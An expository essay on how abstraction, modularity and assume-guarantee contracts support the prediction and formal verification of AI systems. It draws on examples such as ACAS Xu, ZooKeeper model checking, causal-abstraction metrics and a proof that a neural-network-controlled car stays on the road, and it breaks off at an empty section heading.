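# How abstraction and modularity affect the predictability and verification of complex AI systems

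## Why large AI systems are checked in parts

Engineers mainly use abstraction and modularity to make a complex system small enough to reason about. An abstraction is a description of a system that leaves out detail, together with a stated rule that maps detailed states to coarse ones. The temperature of a room, for example, leaves out the motion of individual air molecules, and the rule is an average. A module, or component, is a piece of a system that affects the rest only through a defined interface, which is the fixed set of inputs, outputs and calls through which other pieces can reach it. Engineers relied on both ideas in computer chips, operating systems and aircraft software long before modern AI. AI systems are harder to treat this way because they contain learned components, such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training. A large language model, for example, has billions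 of weights that nobody chose individually.

Two kinds of system are common in research on this problem. One is a controller that contains a neural network. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) use the example of a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At fixed intervals, the car's software passes noisy position readings to a network, which returns a change in velocity. They write the whole system as W(S(N)), where W is a model of the physical world, S is the conventional software and N is the network. They want to prove that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind shifts by at most 1 unit per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. W and S consist of ordinary equations for position and velocity, so a person can read them and take them apart.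 N stores the same quantities as numbers with no evident meaning, and Daggitt and colleagues treat it as a part that can't usefully be divided further.

The other kind is a group of language-model agents. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly picks an action, such as a web search or a piece of code to run, and receives the result before picking the next. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define a group by its agents, the environment they share, the pattern of who can send messages to whom, and the policy that coordinates them. Some groups route everything through an orchestrator, some let the agents talk as peers, and some only merge the finished outputs. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group in which a solver does the task and a tester checks the work. A larger version adds an approver, which makes the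 final assessment and can send the job back to the solver or the tester.

### Prediction and proof

A specification is a precise statement of which behaviour is correct. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, either on every input covered or with a stated probability. Predictability is how well someone can work out, from a description smaller than the system, what the system will do in cases not yet tried. Verification and predictability often do not occur together.

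*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the gap with six imaginary self-driving systems, all of which score 62.5% on average over a range of journeys. Car A does worse on more winding roads, and a simple one-variable curve predicts its results quite well. The results of cars E and F follow a complicated pattern in bends and fog, if they follow one at all. Car A would fail a specification that required safe arrival on every trip, but a passenger with a map could tell which trips to avoid. *PredictaBoard* (2025) formally expresses this idea as a conditional probability, p(V<sub>t+h</sub> | H<sub>≤t</sub>), which is the chance that the output at a later time t+h is valid, given the whole history of use up to time t. An "assessor" is any function that takes a single task and returns its estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the system will get that task right.

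Such forecasts are already useful. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes tasks by how much they demand of various abilities, and profiles 15 language models on the same abilities. It uses these descriptions to predict success on individual new tasks, including tasks from benchmarks not used in the fitting, better than predictors that treat the model as a black box. For agent groups, Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 260 configurations, and it picked the best architecture in 87% of the cases they had held back. The same model explains only about 37% of the variation in how well the groups perform, so it ranks designs much better than it predicts their performance. These forecasts cannot prove how a particular run will go. They may still be the most that anyone can get for general-purpose systems, because, as *Predictable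 Artificial Intelligence* points out, there is no specification to verify such systems against.

A system can also meet its specification and still surprise the people who wrote it. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that periodically advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. Its original form is a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which is too big for older aircraft computers. Designers therefore proposed replacing the table with neural networks of about 3 megabytes, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). The networks became a popular test case for verification tools. Bak and Tran observe in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) that most of this work checked only the networks themselves, testing whether inputs in a given range always produce advice with a given property.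 But collisions result from a sequence of advisories, each of which changes the positions of the aircraft before the next. Bak and Tran analysed the network and aircraft together as a loop. They assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly and an intruder that only flies straight, all of which favour the system, and still found the early prototype unsafe. A network could pass every check on single advisories and still cause a collision, because the specification didn't cover the combined effect of successive advisories.

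### Why nobody checks every case

The most direct way to verify a system is to test it on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this with very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that they had trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64<sup>4</sup> possible inputs, about 16.8 million. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy (99.92% on average, over 151 trained models) and takes about 2<sup>47</sup>, or 140 trillion, arithmetic operations. They chose four numbers because that was the longest input for which this was feasible. A fifth number would have multiplied the possible inputs by 64, to more than a billion.

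Language models handle text as tokens, which are words and word fragments. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>470</sup>, possible prompts of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. A machine that had tested a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10<sup>36</sup> of them.

A system can sometimes be verified even if it has a huge number of states. Model checkers are programs that explore a system's possible states to see whether a property always holds, and some of them store whole sets of states as logical formulas instead of listing each state. *Compositional Reasoning in Model Checking* (Berezin, Campos and Clarke, 1998) reports that this makes it possible to verify systems with as many as 10<sup>120</sup> states. The method works when the states are regular enough for a compact formula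 to describe them. When many processes run side by side, the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of processes, and the formulas may also become too large to handle. One remedy the paper describes is to verify each component in isolation and infer the properties of the whole system from the results.

Checking a system in parts can greatly reduce the number of states to examine. Ten parts with 1,000 states each have 10<sup>30</sup> joint states, but only 10,000 states need examining if each part is checked separately. This reduction holds only if the parts affect each other solely through their interfaces. Suppose that two of the ten also share a file that no interface mentions. Those two must then be examined together, which adds a million joint states to the 8,000 states of the other parts and makes the total about a hundred times larger. If all ten parts use the file,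 all 10<sup>30</sup> joint states must be examined.

To check a system in parts, engineers need a requirement for each part that can be tested on that part alone, in addition to isolating the parts from each other. These requirements must together imply the requirement on the whole system. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need, on average, half of the 100<sup>10</sup> possibilities, or fifty billion billion tries. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the burglar needs only about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all. The dials are equally independent in both safes, but the click lets the burglar test each one without having the other nine right. Engineers write the requirement on a part as a contract, which states what the part assumes about its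 surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds.

### When the parts really are separate

Simon, then a professor of administration at Carnegie, attributed people's ability to understand complex systems to a property he called near-decomposability. His main example is a building whose outside walls are perfect insulators. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and each room is divided into cubicles by thin partitions that hardly insulate. If temperatures vary widely across the building at first, the cubicles within each room reach nearly the same temperature after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After a few days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building.

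Let r<sub>ij</sub> be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference between them, and arrange these numbers in a table with the cubicles of each room next to each other. The large entries then fall into square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and no entry outside the blocks exceeds some small number ε. In any dynamic system with a table of this shape, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. Weak coupling between modules therefore also makes a coarse description good enough, and the map from cubicles to rooms is again an average.

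Simon acknowledged that "vanishingly few" of all conceivable systems have this property, and that the smaller the ε required, the fewer qualify. He still thought them common in nature, because complex things form much faster from stable sub-assemblies than from loose pieces. He also allowed that systems without such a structure may exist but largely escape our understanding. Even his own examples have exceptions. He noted that an economy divides fairly well into industries, but that consumption is strongly tied to most of them. A shared environment could easily link a group of agents in the same way, since two agents that never exchange a message can still overwrite the same file.

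A further difficulty is that the 1962 paper doesn't consider non-linear causes, as *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out. A small heat leak between two rooms has a small effect over an afternoon, but in software a single changed character can send a program down a different branch. A link that is rarely active, or carries very little, may therefore still decide the outcome. This means near-decomposability supports forecasts of typical behaviour better than it supports the claims about every input that verification usually needs.

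Software engineers arrived at a different condition, that modules should not depend on how another module stores its data. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, forms every version of each line that results from moving words one by one from the front to the end, and lists all the versions alphabetically. The conventional design follows the flowchart, with modules for input, shifting, sorting and output that all work on the same tables in memory. In the alternative, one module stores the lines, and the others have to call it to get, for instance, the third character of the second word of line 12. If the programmers later decide to stop packing four characters into each unit of memory, they must change every module that touches the text in the flowchart design, but only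 the storage module in the alternative.

Parnas called his criterion information hiding. Each module hides one design decision from the others, preferably a difficult one or one likely to change, and its interface reveals as little as possible about how the module works. He found that his own design fell short of this standard because the shifting module's interface specified the order in which it would deliver its lines. No other module needed that order, and specifying it ruled out some good ways of building the module.

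Parnas acknowledged that his evidence was slight. It consisted of a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two and his "subjective judgment" that the second design was easier to understand. *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*, by Parnas, Clements and Weiss, describes a harder test, the redesign of the flight software for the A-7E, a US Navy aircraft. Its definition of module structure includes the assumptions that the team behind each module may make about the other modules, which is close to what a verifier needs. The principle still worked, but the design had hundreds of modules, and the team had to write a guide so that maintainers could find the right one. Some information also could not be confined to one module. Facts about replaceable hardware belong in a single module, but diagnostic messages about that hardware have to reach the modules that display them to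 users and maintainers. The team marked such interfaces as restricted and limited their use.

Information hiding guards against undeclared assumptions. Parnas gives an example in his slides, *Modularization by Information Hiding*. At Philips, compiler and database experts agreed on a data format over lunch and wrote it on a napkin, which somebody copied and filed. The format later changed, but nobody updated the napkin. The two components did not work because they depended on each other through a fact stated in neither interface.

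Simon's condition concerns how strongly the parts of a running system affect each other, while Parnas's concerns what the builders of one part may assume about another. Parnas said explicitly that his two designs could produce the same running program, so a tidy module diagram is not evidence that the running parts are isolated. In the crosswind car, the boundary around the network appears to meet both conditions, since two sensor readings go in and one change of velocity comes out. But no designer assigned responsibilities inside the network, so there is no list of the design decisions that each part hides.

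Agent groups have the opposite problem. Their modules have names and job descriptions, but the interface is free text, and a message of 100 tokens can take any of 10<sup>470</sup> values. A solver's message may contain details of its method that the tester comes to rely on. It may also leave out something the tester needs. Kim and colleagues describe messages between agents as a lossy compression of what each agent knows, and the agents' views of their shared environment diverge as they work.

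## Choosing a level of description and testing whether it predicts

Every abstraction leaves something out. Whether the omission does harm depends on the claim an engineer wants to make, so a description that is adequate for one claim can be inadequate for another. To show that a failure never happens, the engineer needs an over-approximation, which is a description that allows everything the real system can do. It may also allow things the real system can't do, so it can raise false alarms, but it misses no violation. To forecast what the system will do after someone changes part of it, the engineer needs a causal abstraction, which is a coarse model whose predictions still hold when someone intervenes on the detailed system.

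### Ruling out failures with a coarse model

Suppose a robot starts at cell 0 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 99. It moves forward at most 5 cells per step, and its program stops forward movement from cell 80 onwards. Cell 99 has a wall, so reaching it counts as a crash. The real robot never gets past cell 84, which it can reach by moving 5 cells from cell 79.

An engineer who wants fewer states might group the cells into 0–89 and 90–99. For the model to be safe, a coarse state has to count as a crash if any cell in it does, so 90–99 counts as one. The engineer's tool might then translate the program's rules one at a time. A robot in 0–89 may still have permission to move, because cells 0 to 79 allow it. A move from 0–89 can end in 90–99, because cells 85 to 89 are close enough. Together, the two translated rules let the robot drive from 0–89 into the wall. No single cell satisfies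 both conditions, but the coarse model doesn't record which cells satisfy which.

Splitting the first group at 80 removes the false alarm. The robot can get no further than 80–89 from 0–79, and the stop rule applies to every cell in 80–89. Applying both rules to each cell before grouping the cells would also have avoided the alarm, because the tool would then have found no step from 0–89 to 90–99. This often takes too much computation for large designs, so tools group first and raise some extra false alarms.

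*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) automated the search for such splits. The tool first groups values that satisfy exactly the same conditions in the program and the specification. For the robot, the conditions "at cell 80 or beyond" and "at cell 99" would give the groups 0–79, 80–98 and 99, which are already enough to rule out the crash. The tool then runs a model checker on the coarse model. If the property holds there, it also holds in the real system. If it fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, a path through the coarse states that ends in a violation, and the tool tests whether any real run follows it.

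To do this, the tool starts with the real initial states in the first group, finds which states in the second group they can reach in one step, and continues along the path. If it can reach no states in the next group, the counterexample is false. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with twelve states in four groups of three. The coarse path passes through all four groups, but real runs reach the third group (states 7, 8 and 9) only at state 9, and only state 7 has a step into the fourth group. The tool therefore splits the third group to separate states 7 and 9, then checks again. The splitting must eventually end because no group can shrink below one state. Finding the split that adds the fewest groups is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it, so the tool uses a quick rule that may split more than necessary.

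The largest test was a Fujitsu multimedia processor that two leading model checkers could not handle. The new tool completed the check with 144 variables abstracted and three rounds of refinement, and it found a bug that nobody had noticed. However, Fujitsu's engineers had already cut the design by hand from about 61,500 lines to 10,600. A proof about the shortened design applies to the full chip only if the engineers' cuts also preserved all of its real behaviours.

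Even a correct over-approximation can prove only claims about every run, such as "the robot never crashes". It can't show that the robot is able to reach cell 84, because the coarse model's path to that cell might not exist in the real system. A model in which any state can follow any other is also a valid over-approximation, but it is too loose to prove anything useful. Much of the work on verifying neural networks applies the same principle to intervals of numbers instead of groups of states, and the main difficulty is again keeping false alarms few enough for a proof to succeed.

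### Fine detail in one part, coarse detail elsewhere

A coarse description can also err in the opposite direction by leaving out things the system does. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (Ouyang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from ZooKeeper, a widely used program that keeps data consistent across several servers. When a new server becomes leader, each follower must record the number of the new leader's term and accept the leader's history of transactions. The existing formal specification treats these as one indivisible step. The Java code records the number, then hands the history to a separate thread, which writes it to disk later. A server that crashes before that write has the new number without the history.

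The specification contains no such state, so a model checker cannot find a bug that depends on it. Ouyang and colleagues inspected specifications of five other distributed systems and found that these also often left out concurrency within a single server. Adding the missing steps everywhere is not practical, because even without them, a check of the full ZooKeeper specification with three servers did not finish in ten days.

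Their remedy was to write each phase of the protocol at several levels of detail and combine the versions as needed. To study how servers copy transactions, they described that part in fine detail and collapsed the eight actions that elect and establish a leader into one. Their timings show that both changes matter:

| Choosing a leader | Copying transactions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original detail | Original detail | No violation in 24 hours |
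| Coarse | Original detail | Finished in about 12 minutes with no violation |
| Original detail | Fine | First violation after about 8.5 hours |
| Coarse | Fine | First violation after 11 seconds |

The second row is the most worrying because the check ran to completion and passed code that should have failed. Across the whole project, the method found six severe bugs, including some that cause data loss, and finding five of them required the fine-grained parts. It also took no more than five minutes each to show that four proposed repairs still broke the rules.

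Coarsening one module is safe for the module under study if it keeps every variable that the module under study depends on, every variable that the modules share, and every update to those variables. For example, coarsening can remove a server's current vote, because only that server reads it, but must keep the server's resulting role as leader or follower. Ouyang and colleagues prove that, under this rule, the module under study passes through exactly the same sequences of states as before. The proof only relates one specification to another, so they check the specifications against the Java code by replaying randomly chosen runs of the model on the real program. They acknowledge that this can miss behaviour that the specification lacks.

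### Predicting the effect of a change

An intervention sets part of a system to a chosen value, whatever would normally have determined it. Causal abstraction compares two ways of predicting the result. One is to intervene on the detailed system, let it run and then coarsen the outcome. The other is to coarsen first, by translating the intervention into coarse terms and running the coarse model. The coarse model is a causal abstraction if both routes always end in the same place:

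τ(M<sub>i</sub>) = H<sub>ω(i)</sub> for every allowed intervention i.

Here M<sub>i</sub> is the outcome of the detailed model M after intervention i, and H<sub>ω(i)</sub> is the outcome of the coarse model H after the corresponding intervention ω(i). *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) calls τ the state map and ω the intervention map. The error for intervention i is D(τ(M<sub>i</sub>), H<sub>ω(i)</sub>), where D is a distance measure. An overall score is the average or the largest of these errors.

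*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which insurers offer three plans. Plans 1 and 3 pay out on 90% of claims, and plan 2 on 10%. Plans 1 and 2 are inexpensive, so an analyst merges them into "cheap" and keeps plan 3 as "expensive". Customers with cheap plans are split evenly between plans 1 and 2, so 50% of their claims succeed, and a coarse model with that figure matches the records perfectly. But if an insurer moves a customer to plan 1, the model treats this as giving the customer a cheap plan and predicts 50%, when the true figure is 90%. For plan 2, its prediction is 40 percentage points too high, and any other single figure would be off by more than 40 points for one of the two plans. If the analyst had merged plans 1 and 3 as "generous" instead, the model would have predicted the right approval rate for every plan.

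Most definitions of causal abstraction let two detailed values share a coarse value only if they have the same downstream effects, and the example violates this condition. Xia and Bareinboim propose to handle violations by treating "give the customer a cheap plan" as a random draw from the cheap plans. The 50% is then correct for the draw, but still not for either plan.

The coarse figure also depends on who sells the plans. In the example, two insurers are equally common. The first sells its cheap customers mostly plan 1, and the second sells them mostly plan 2. Their cheap customers succeed with 74% and 26% of claims, respectively. If the second insurer took over the whole market, the coarse figure would fall from 50% to 26%, although no plan had changed. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) classify abstractions by how much of this variation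 they can undergo and still hold. Some hold in one fixed environment, and "uniform" ones hold in every possible environment, which nobody can check from data. They aim for maps between these two, which keep the worst-case error low in all environments within a set distance of the observed one. Someone who relies on a coarse model of an AI system after its users or tasks have changed needs an abstraction at least this robust.

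### When a level predicts itself

A coarse description is most convenient when it can be used to predict its own future without the details. Let X be the detailed state and Z the coarse one. Z is informationally closed if its future can be predicted as well from its history as from the full detailed history, that is, if I(Z<sub>next</sub>; X<sub>past</sub> | Z<sub>past</sub>) = 0. The left-hand side is the extra information the details give about the next coarse state once the coarse history is known. In Simon's building, the average temperatures of the rooms are nearly informationally closed after the first few hours.

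The robot's coarse model is not closed. Cells 3 and 78 have the same coarse state because both are in the group 0–79, but a robot can leave the group in one step from cell 78 and needs at least sixteen from cell 3. The groups are good enough to prove that the robot never hits the wall, but they are nearly useless for predicting when it will stop.

Clarke and colleagues also use the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The coarse model merges green and yellow into "go". If it uses only the current state, it can't predict whether red will follow "go", and it allows "go" to continue forever. With the last two readings, the forecast is exact, since "red, go" means the light is green and "go, go" means it is yellow. Here, remembering one more reading works as well as splitting "go" into green and yellow.

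But suppose a technician forces the light from red straight to yellow. The coarse history is again "red, go", so the forecast is "go", but the light turns red. The description was informationally closed in normal operation but failed under the technician's intervention. For causal closure, every detailed way of bringing about a coarse state must have the same coarse consequences. The merged insurance plans also fail this test. Past records alone cannot establish causal closure, because they may not include interventions like the technician's.

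### Measuring whether a description is right

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) asked which measures can tell a correct coarse description from an incorrect one. They assembled ten simulated systems whose correct descriptions are known, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, a microprocessor, and a small transformer compiled from a sorting program. For each system, they made incorrect descriptions by altering the model, the map or the conditions of use. They then ran more than thirty measures on the correct and incorrect descriptions.

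Measures of how well a description fits observed outputs, of sensitivity to inputs, and of the information stored inside the system did not reliably separate the two. Causal measures did much better, but only the versions that also checked the unmapped variables, the parts that the description treats as irrelevant, passed every test. For example, a description of a neural network might assign a meaning to 20 neurons and imply that the rest don't affect the behaviour in question. Méloux and colleagues check this by overwriting the unmapped variables with random values and counting any change in the coarse result as an error. Without this step, the same measures missed two of six deliberately subtle faults.

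Interchange intervention accuracy, a popular measure for neural networks, detected only two of the six. To compute it, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy part of the internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the coarse model predicts. The measure is weak partly because it tests only the final output, so it can miss errors in the intermediate steps.

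For most of the systems, about 30 sampled interventions were enough to expose a wrong description. That number applies to frequent errors. If a description is wrong for a fraction p of interventions, the number of samples needed to find the error is proportional to 1/p, regardless of the system's size. For an error that occurs once in a million interventions, a 95% chance of finding it requires about three million samples. Thirty interventions can therefore reject a bad explanation of typical behaviour, but they provide almost no evidence about rare failures, for which an over-approximation is the better tool.

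The result also depends on how many internal values the test changes. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) took a network that recognises handwritten digits, compressed one layer from 512 units to 256, and tested whether the smaller version responded in the same way when internal values were swapped. The two versions agreed in 98% of trials when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 56% when the chance was 50%. There is no single true score, so a score means little unless it is reported with the interventions used. Asiaee adds confidence bounds that stay valid even if the tester keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. At the 10% swap rate, 93 trials were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%.

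All of these tests start from a proposed description, and proposing one can be harder than testing it. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor. The methods did not recover its meaningful high-level properties, even though the researchers could observe everything in it and its designers had built it in neat modules. The best causal measures worked well on the microprocessor in the benchmark, but there the researchers already had the right description and had written the map by hand. Saulus and colleagues try to learn the coarse model from the detailed measurements, and prove that this works if many low-level variables share the same few causes and effects. Whether large language models have that structure is an open question.

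### When the map does all the work

In a neural network, a concept usually spreads over many neurons, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes, so no separate group of neurons corresponds to a variable of the coarse model. Researchers therefore transform the network's internal state into new coordinates and look for the variables there. They usually allow only linear transformations, such as rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without some such limit, any network that solves a task counts as implementing any algorithm for that task, so the test can't distinguish between algorithms.

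The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer has some state leading to each possible output, and that the network has enough neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order. Under these assumptions, the internal state still identifies the input, so a flexible enough transformation can compute the algorithm's variables from that state and map them to an internal state that produces the required output. The network only has to carry the information, because the transformation performs the algorithm.

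This also happens in practice. In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The coarse algorithm had a single inner variable for the order of the names. With a flexible transformation, Sutter and colleagues got a perfect score even on models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Linear transformations came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a transformation from limited data, and Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting. The experimental results are harder to dismiss, because the researchers scored the transformations on examples they hadn't used to fit them.

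*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem for unrestricted maps and suggests narrowing them with a separate theory of what it takes for an internal state to represent something. No such theory is widely accepted yet. Méloux and colleagues instead restrict the map by giving each coarse variable a separate set of detailed variables, intervening on several variables at once, and testing the unmapped ones. They say these restrictions reduce the problem but don't remove it.

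*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can connect unrelated features of a network in a way that imitates the variable someone is looking for. With a somewhat more expressive map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. A sensible control is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores as well as the original, the score is evidence about the map rather than about anything the network learned.

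Even when a coarse model and a detailed model of a network agree on every corresponding intervention, an engineer may not know which part of the network to watch or replace. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that such agreement can leave open where in the detailed model each coarse variable sits. The map between the models settles this only if it assigns each coarse variable its own block of detailed variables, with no overlap between blocks.

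## Dividing a system and deriving what each part must guarantee

Once engineers have chosen the parts of a system and a level of description, they need a contract for each part. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about the part's surroundings and G is what the part must guarantee. A part satisfies its contract if A ⇒ G is true of everything it can do. If the surroundings violate A, the part satisfies the contract whatever it does.

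In ordinary software the parts are often single functions. *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a short program that reverses a list. Its "swap" function exchanges two entries. The contract for swap assumes that both positions lie in memory the program may write to, and guarantees that the two values change places and nothing else changes. A second function, "reverse", calls swap repeatedly. To verify reverse, a tool checks that every call uses valid positions, then relies on swap's guarantee without examining swap's code again.

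A wrong contract can make a proof fail even when all the code is right. The contract of reverse might guarantee nothing about the order of the finished list, so its caller can't prove anything that depends on that order. The contract of swap might assume too much, for example that the first position is never before the second. Or the contract of reverse might not assume that the list is in valid memory, so reverse can't satisfy swap's assumption. Adding that assumption to reverse fixes this last problem, but every function that calls reverse must then be proved to pass it a list in valid memory.

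### Replacing and combining contracts

A contract (A′, G′) refines another contract (A, G) if

A ⇒ A′ and (A ∧ G′) ⇒ G.

A new contract refines an old one if it assumes no more than the old one and guarantees at least as much wherever the old assumption holds. An engineer can swap in a part that satisfies the new contract without redoing the proof about the whole system. Suppose a controller must stay within 1.25 of an ideal value for sensor readings up to 3.25. A controller that stays within 1 for readings up to 4 satisfies a refinement of this contract. A controller that stays within 0.1 only for readings up to 3 does not, even though it is more accurate over that range.

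To combine two contracts, write K<sub>1</sub> for A<sub>1</sub> ⇒ G<sub>1</sub> and K<sub>2</sub> for A<sub>2</sub> ⇒ G<sub>2</sub>. The combined contract guarantees K<sub>1</sub> ∧ K<sub>2</sub>, and it assumes the weakest A for which

(A ∧ K<sub>2</sub>) ⇒ A<sub>1</sub> and (A ∧ K<sub>1</sub>) ⇒ A<sub>2</sub>.

Each part can therefore supply some of what the other assumes, and the pair's assumption A only has to cover the rest. For example, a sensor might be accurate to within 0.25 at temperatures above freezing, and a controller might assume that the sensor's readings are at most 3.25. It is then enough for the pair to assume that the temperature is above freezing and the true position is at most 3.

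The formulas use K instead of G because contracts can be circular, with each one's guarantee fulfilling the other's assumption. For example, two agents might each guarantee to eventually send a result if the other eventually sends one. Both contracts are satisfied even if the agents wait for each other forever, so we can't combine them to conclude that either agent will send a result. A circular argument is only sound if something breaks the circle, usually the order of events in time.

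### A proof that the car stays on the road

The crosswind car of Daggitt and colleagues has a circle of this kind. To prove a safety property Φ of the whole system W(S(N)), Daggitt and colleagues look for a property ψ of the network alone that makes both of these statements true:

ψ(N) and ∀f. ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))).

The left-hand statement says that the network N satisfies ψ, and a specialised solver can check this. The right-hand statement says that the system would be safe if the network were replaced by any function f that satisfies ψ. This second statement contains no weights, so a person can prove it with ordinary algebra. Together, the two statements imply that the real system is safe.

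In slides on the example, Daggitt (2026) defines the road as all positions from −3 to 3. At each step t, the wind speed w changes by some d of at most 1 in either direction. The position p, the sensor reading s and the car's velocity v then follow from these rules:

p<sub>t</sub> = p<sub>t−1</sub> + v<sub>t−1</sub> + w<sub>t</sub>

s<sub>t</sub> = p<sub>t</sub> + e<sub>t</sub>, where the error e<sub>t</sub> is at most 0.25 in either direction

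v<sub>t</sub> = v<sub>t−1</sub> + N(s<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t−1</sub>)

The contract ψ applies when both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25. It requires that

|N(s<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t−1</sub>) + 2s<sub>t</sub> − s<sub>t−1</sub>| < 1.25.

For example, suppose the last two readings were 1 and 2. If the car keeps the same velocity, it will be at 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 next. The ideal change of velocity is therefore −3, which would bring the car back to the centre of the road in one step. The contract allows the network to output any change between −4.25 and −1.75.

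The network never measures the wind, which may become arbitrarily strong as long as it changes slowly. A version of the problem by Imandra, a company that makes automated reasoning software, states this explicitly. The strength of the wind doesn't matter because the car's last movement, p<sub>t</sub> − p<sub>t−1</sub>, already includes it. Substituting that movement for v<sub>t−1</sub> + w<sub>t</sub> gives the next position:

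p<sub>t+1</sub> = 2p<sub>t</sub> − p<sub>t−1</sub> + N(s<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t−1</sub>) + d<sub>t+1</sub>

Replacing each position on the right with its reading minus the sensor error gives

p<sub>t+1</sub> = [N(s<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t−1</sub>) + 2s<sub>t</sub> − s<sub>t−1</sub>] − 2e<sub>t</sub> + e<sub>t−1</sub> + d<sub>t+1</sub>.

The contract keeps the bracket below 1.25. The newer sensor error contributes at most 0.5, the older one at most 0.25 and the wind at most 1. The four bounds add up to 3, so the next position is less than 3 from the centre and the car is still on the road.

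The contract applies only to readings of at most 3.25, and the readings are certain to be that small only if the car is on the road, which is what the proof is supposed to establish. Induction over time resolves this circularity. Suppose the car starts at rest in the centre with no wind. Its first step takes it at most 1 unit away, so its first two positions are on the road. Whenever two successive positions are on the road, both readings are at most 3.25, the contract applies, and the next position is on the road too. Each step of the argument relies only on earlier positions, and the argument extends to any number of steps. According to Daggitt and colleagues, tools that instead compute all the states the network and car could reach together rarely get beyond a few hundred steps.

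A less accurate sensor leaves the network less room to deviate from the ideal value. If the sensor error can be as large as e, the two errors contribute up to 3e, and the network's permitted deviation shrinks from 1.25 to 2 − 3e. With an error of 0.5, the network must stay within 0.5 of the ideal value for readings up to 3.5. With an error of two thirds, no tolerance is left, and this argument can't support any trained network. A team that buys a cheaper, less accurate sensor therefore has to verify the network again, even though the network and its interface haven't changed.

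### Keeping the two proofs consistent

The network solver and the person doing the algebra must use exactly the same ψ. Suppose the solver's version covers only readings up to 3, because the road ends there. The network might satisfy that version, but a car at 2.9 can produce a reading of 3.1, where that version places no requirement on the network. Daggitt and colleagues know of only one earlier project that verified systems of this kind by splitting the proof, and its researchers joined the two halves by hand.

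Their own tool, Vehicle, is a small language in which an engineer writes ψ once. Vehicle translates it into a training objective for the network, queries for a network solver called Marabou, and a statement for a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. It works with four proof assistants, and Daggitt and colleagues proved the car safe in all of them. The proof assistant never loads the network's weights. It treats N as an unknown function and takes ψ as an axiom. Loading real networks seems impractical, since the format used by PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, has 3,500 different operators and earlier attempts supported three. For two of the proof assistants, Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file so that they can detect later changes to it. The drawback is that the whole proof now relies on Vehicle's translation and the solver's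 answer.

The car model describes positions only at fixed moments, a simplification that Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge. They also applied the method to a continuous process, a simulated device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose from the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Φ is the property that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit. The network's contract is that the current concentration plus the peak that the new dose would cause on its own stays within that limit. If the limit is 40 units and the patient is at 25, the new dose may add at most 15 at its peak.

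This contract is sufficient because the device waits for each dose to peak before it gives the next. The amount left from earlier doses can then only decline, so the total never exceeds the sum that the contract limits. The proof depends on this wait, which the rest of the device must guarantee. The contract also does not ensure that the treatment works, since a network that always outputs a dose of zero would satisfy it.

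### Deriving the contract from the rest of the system

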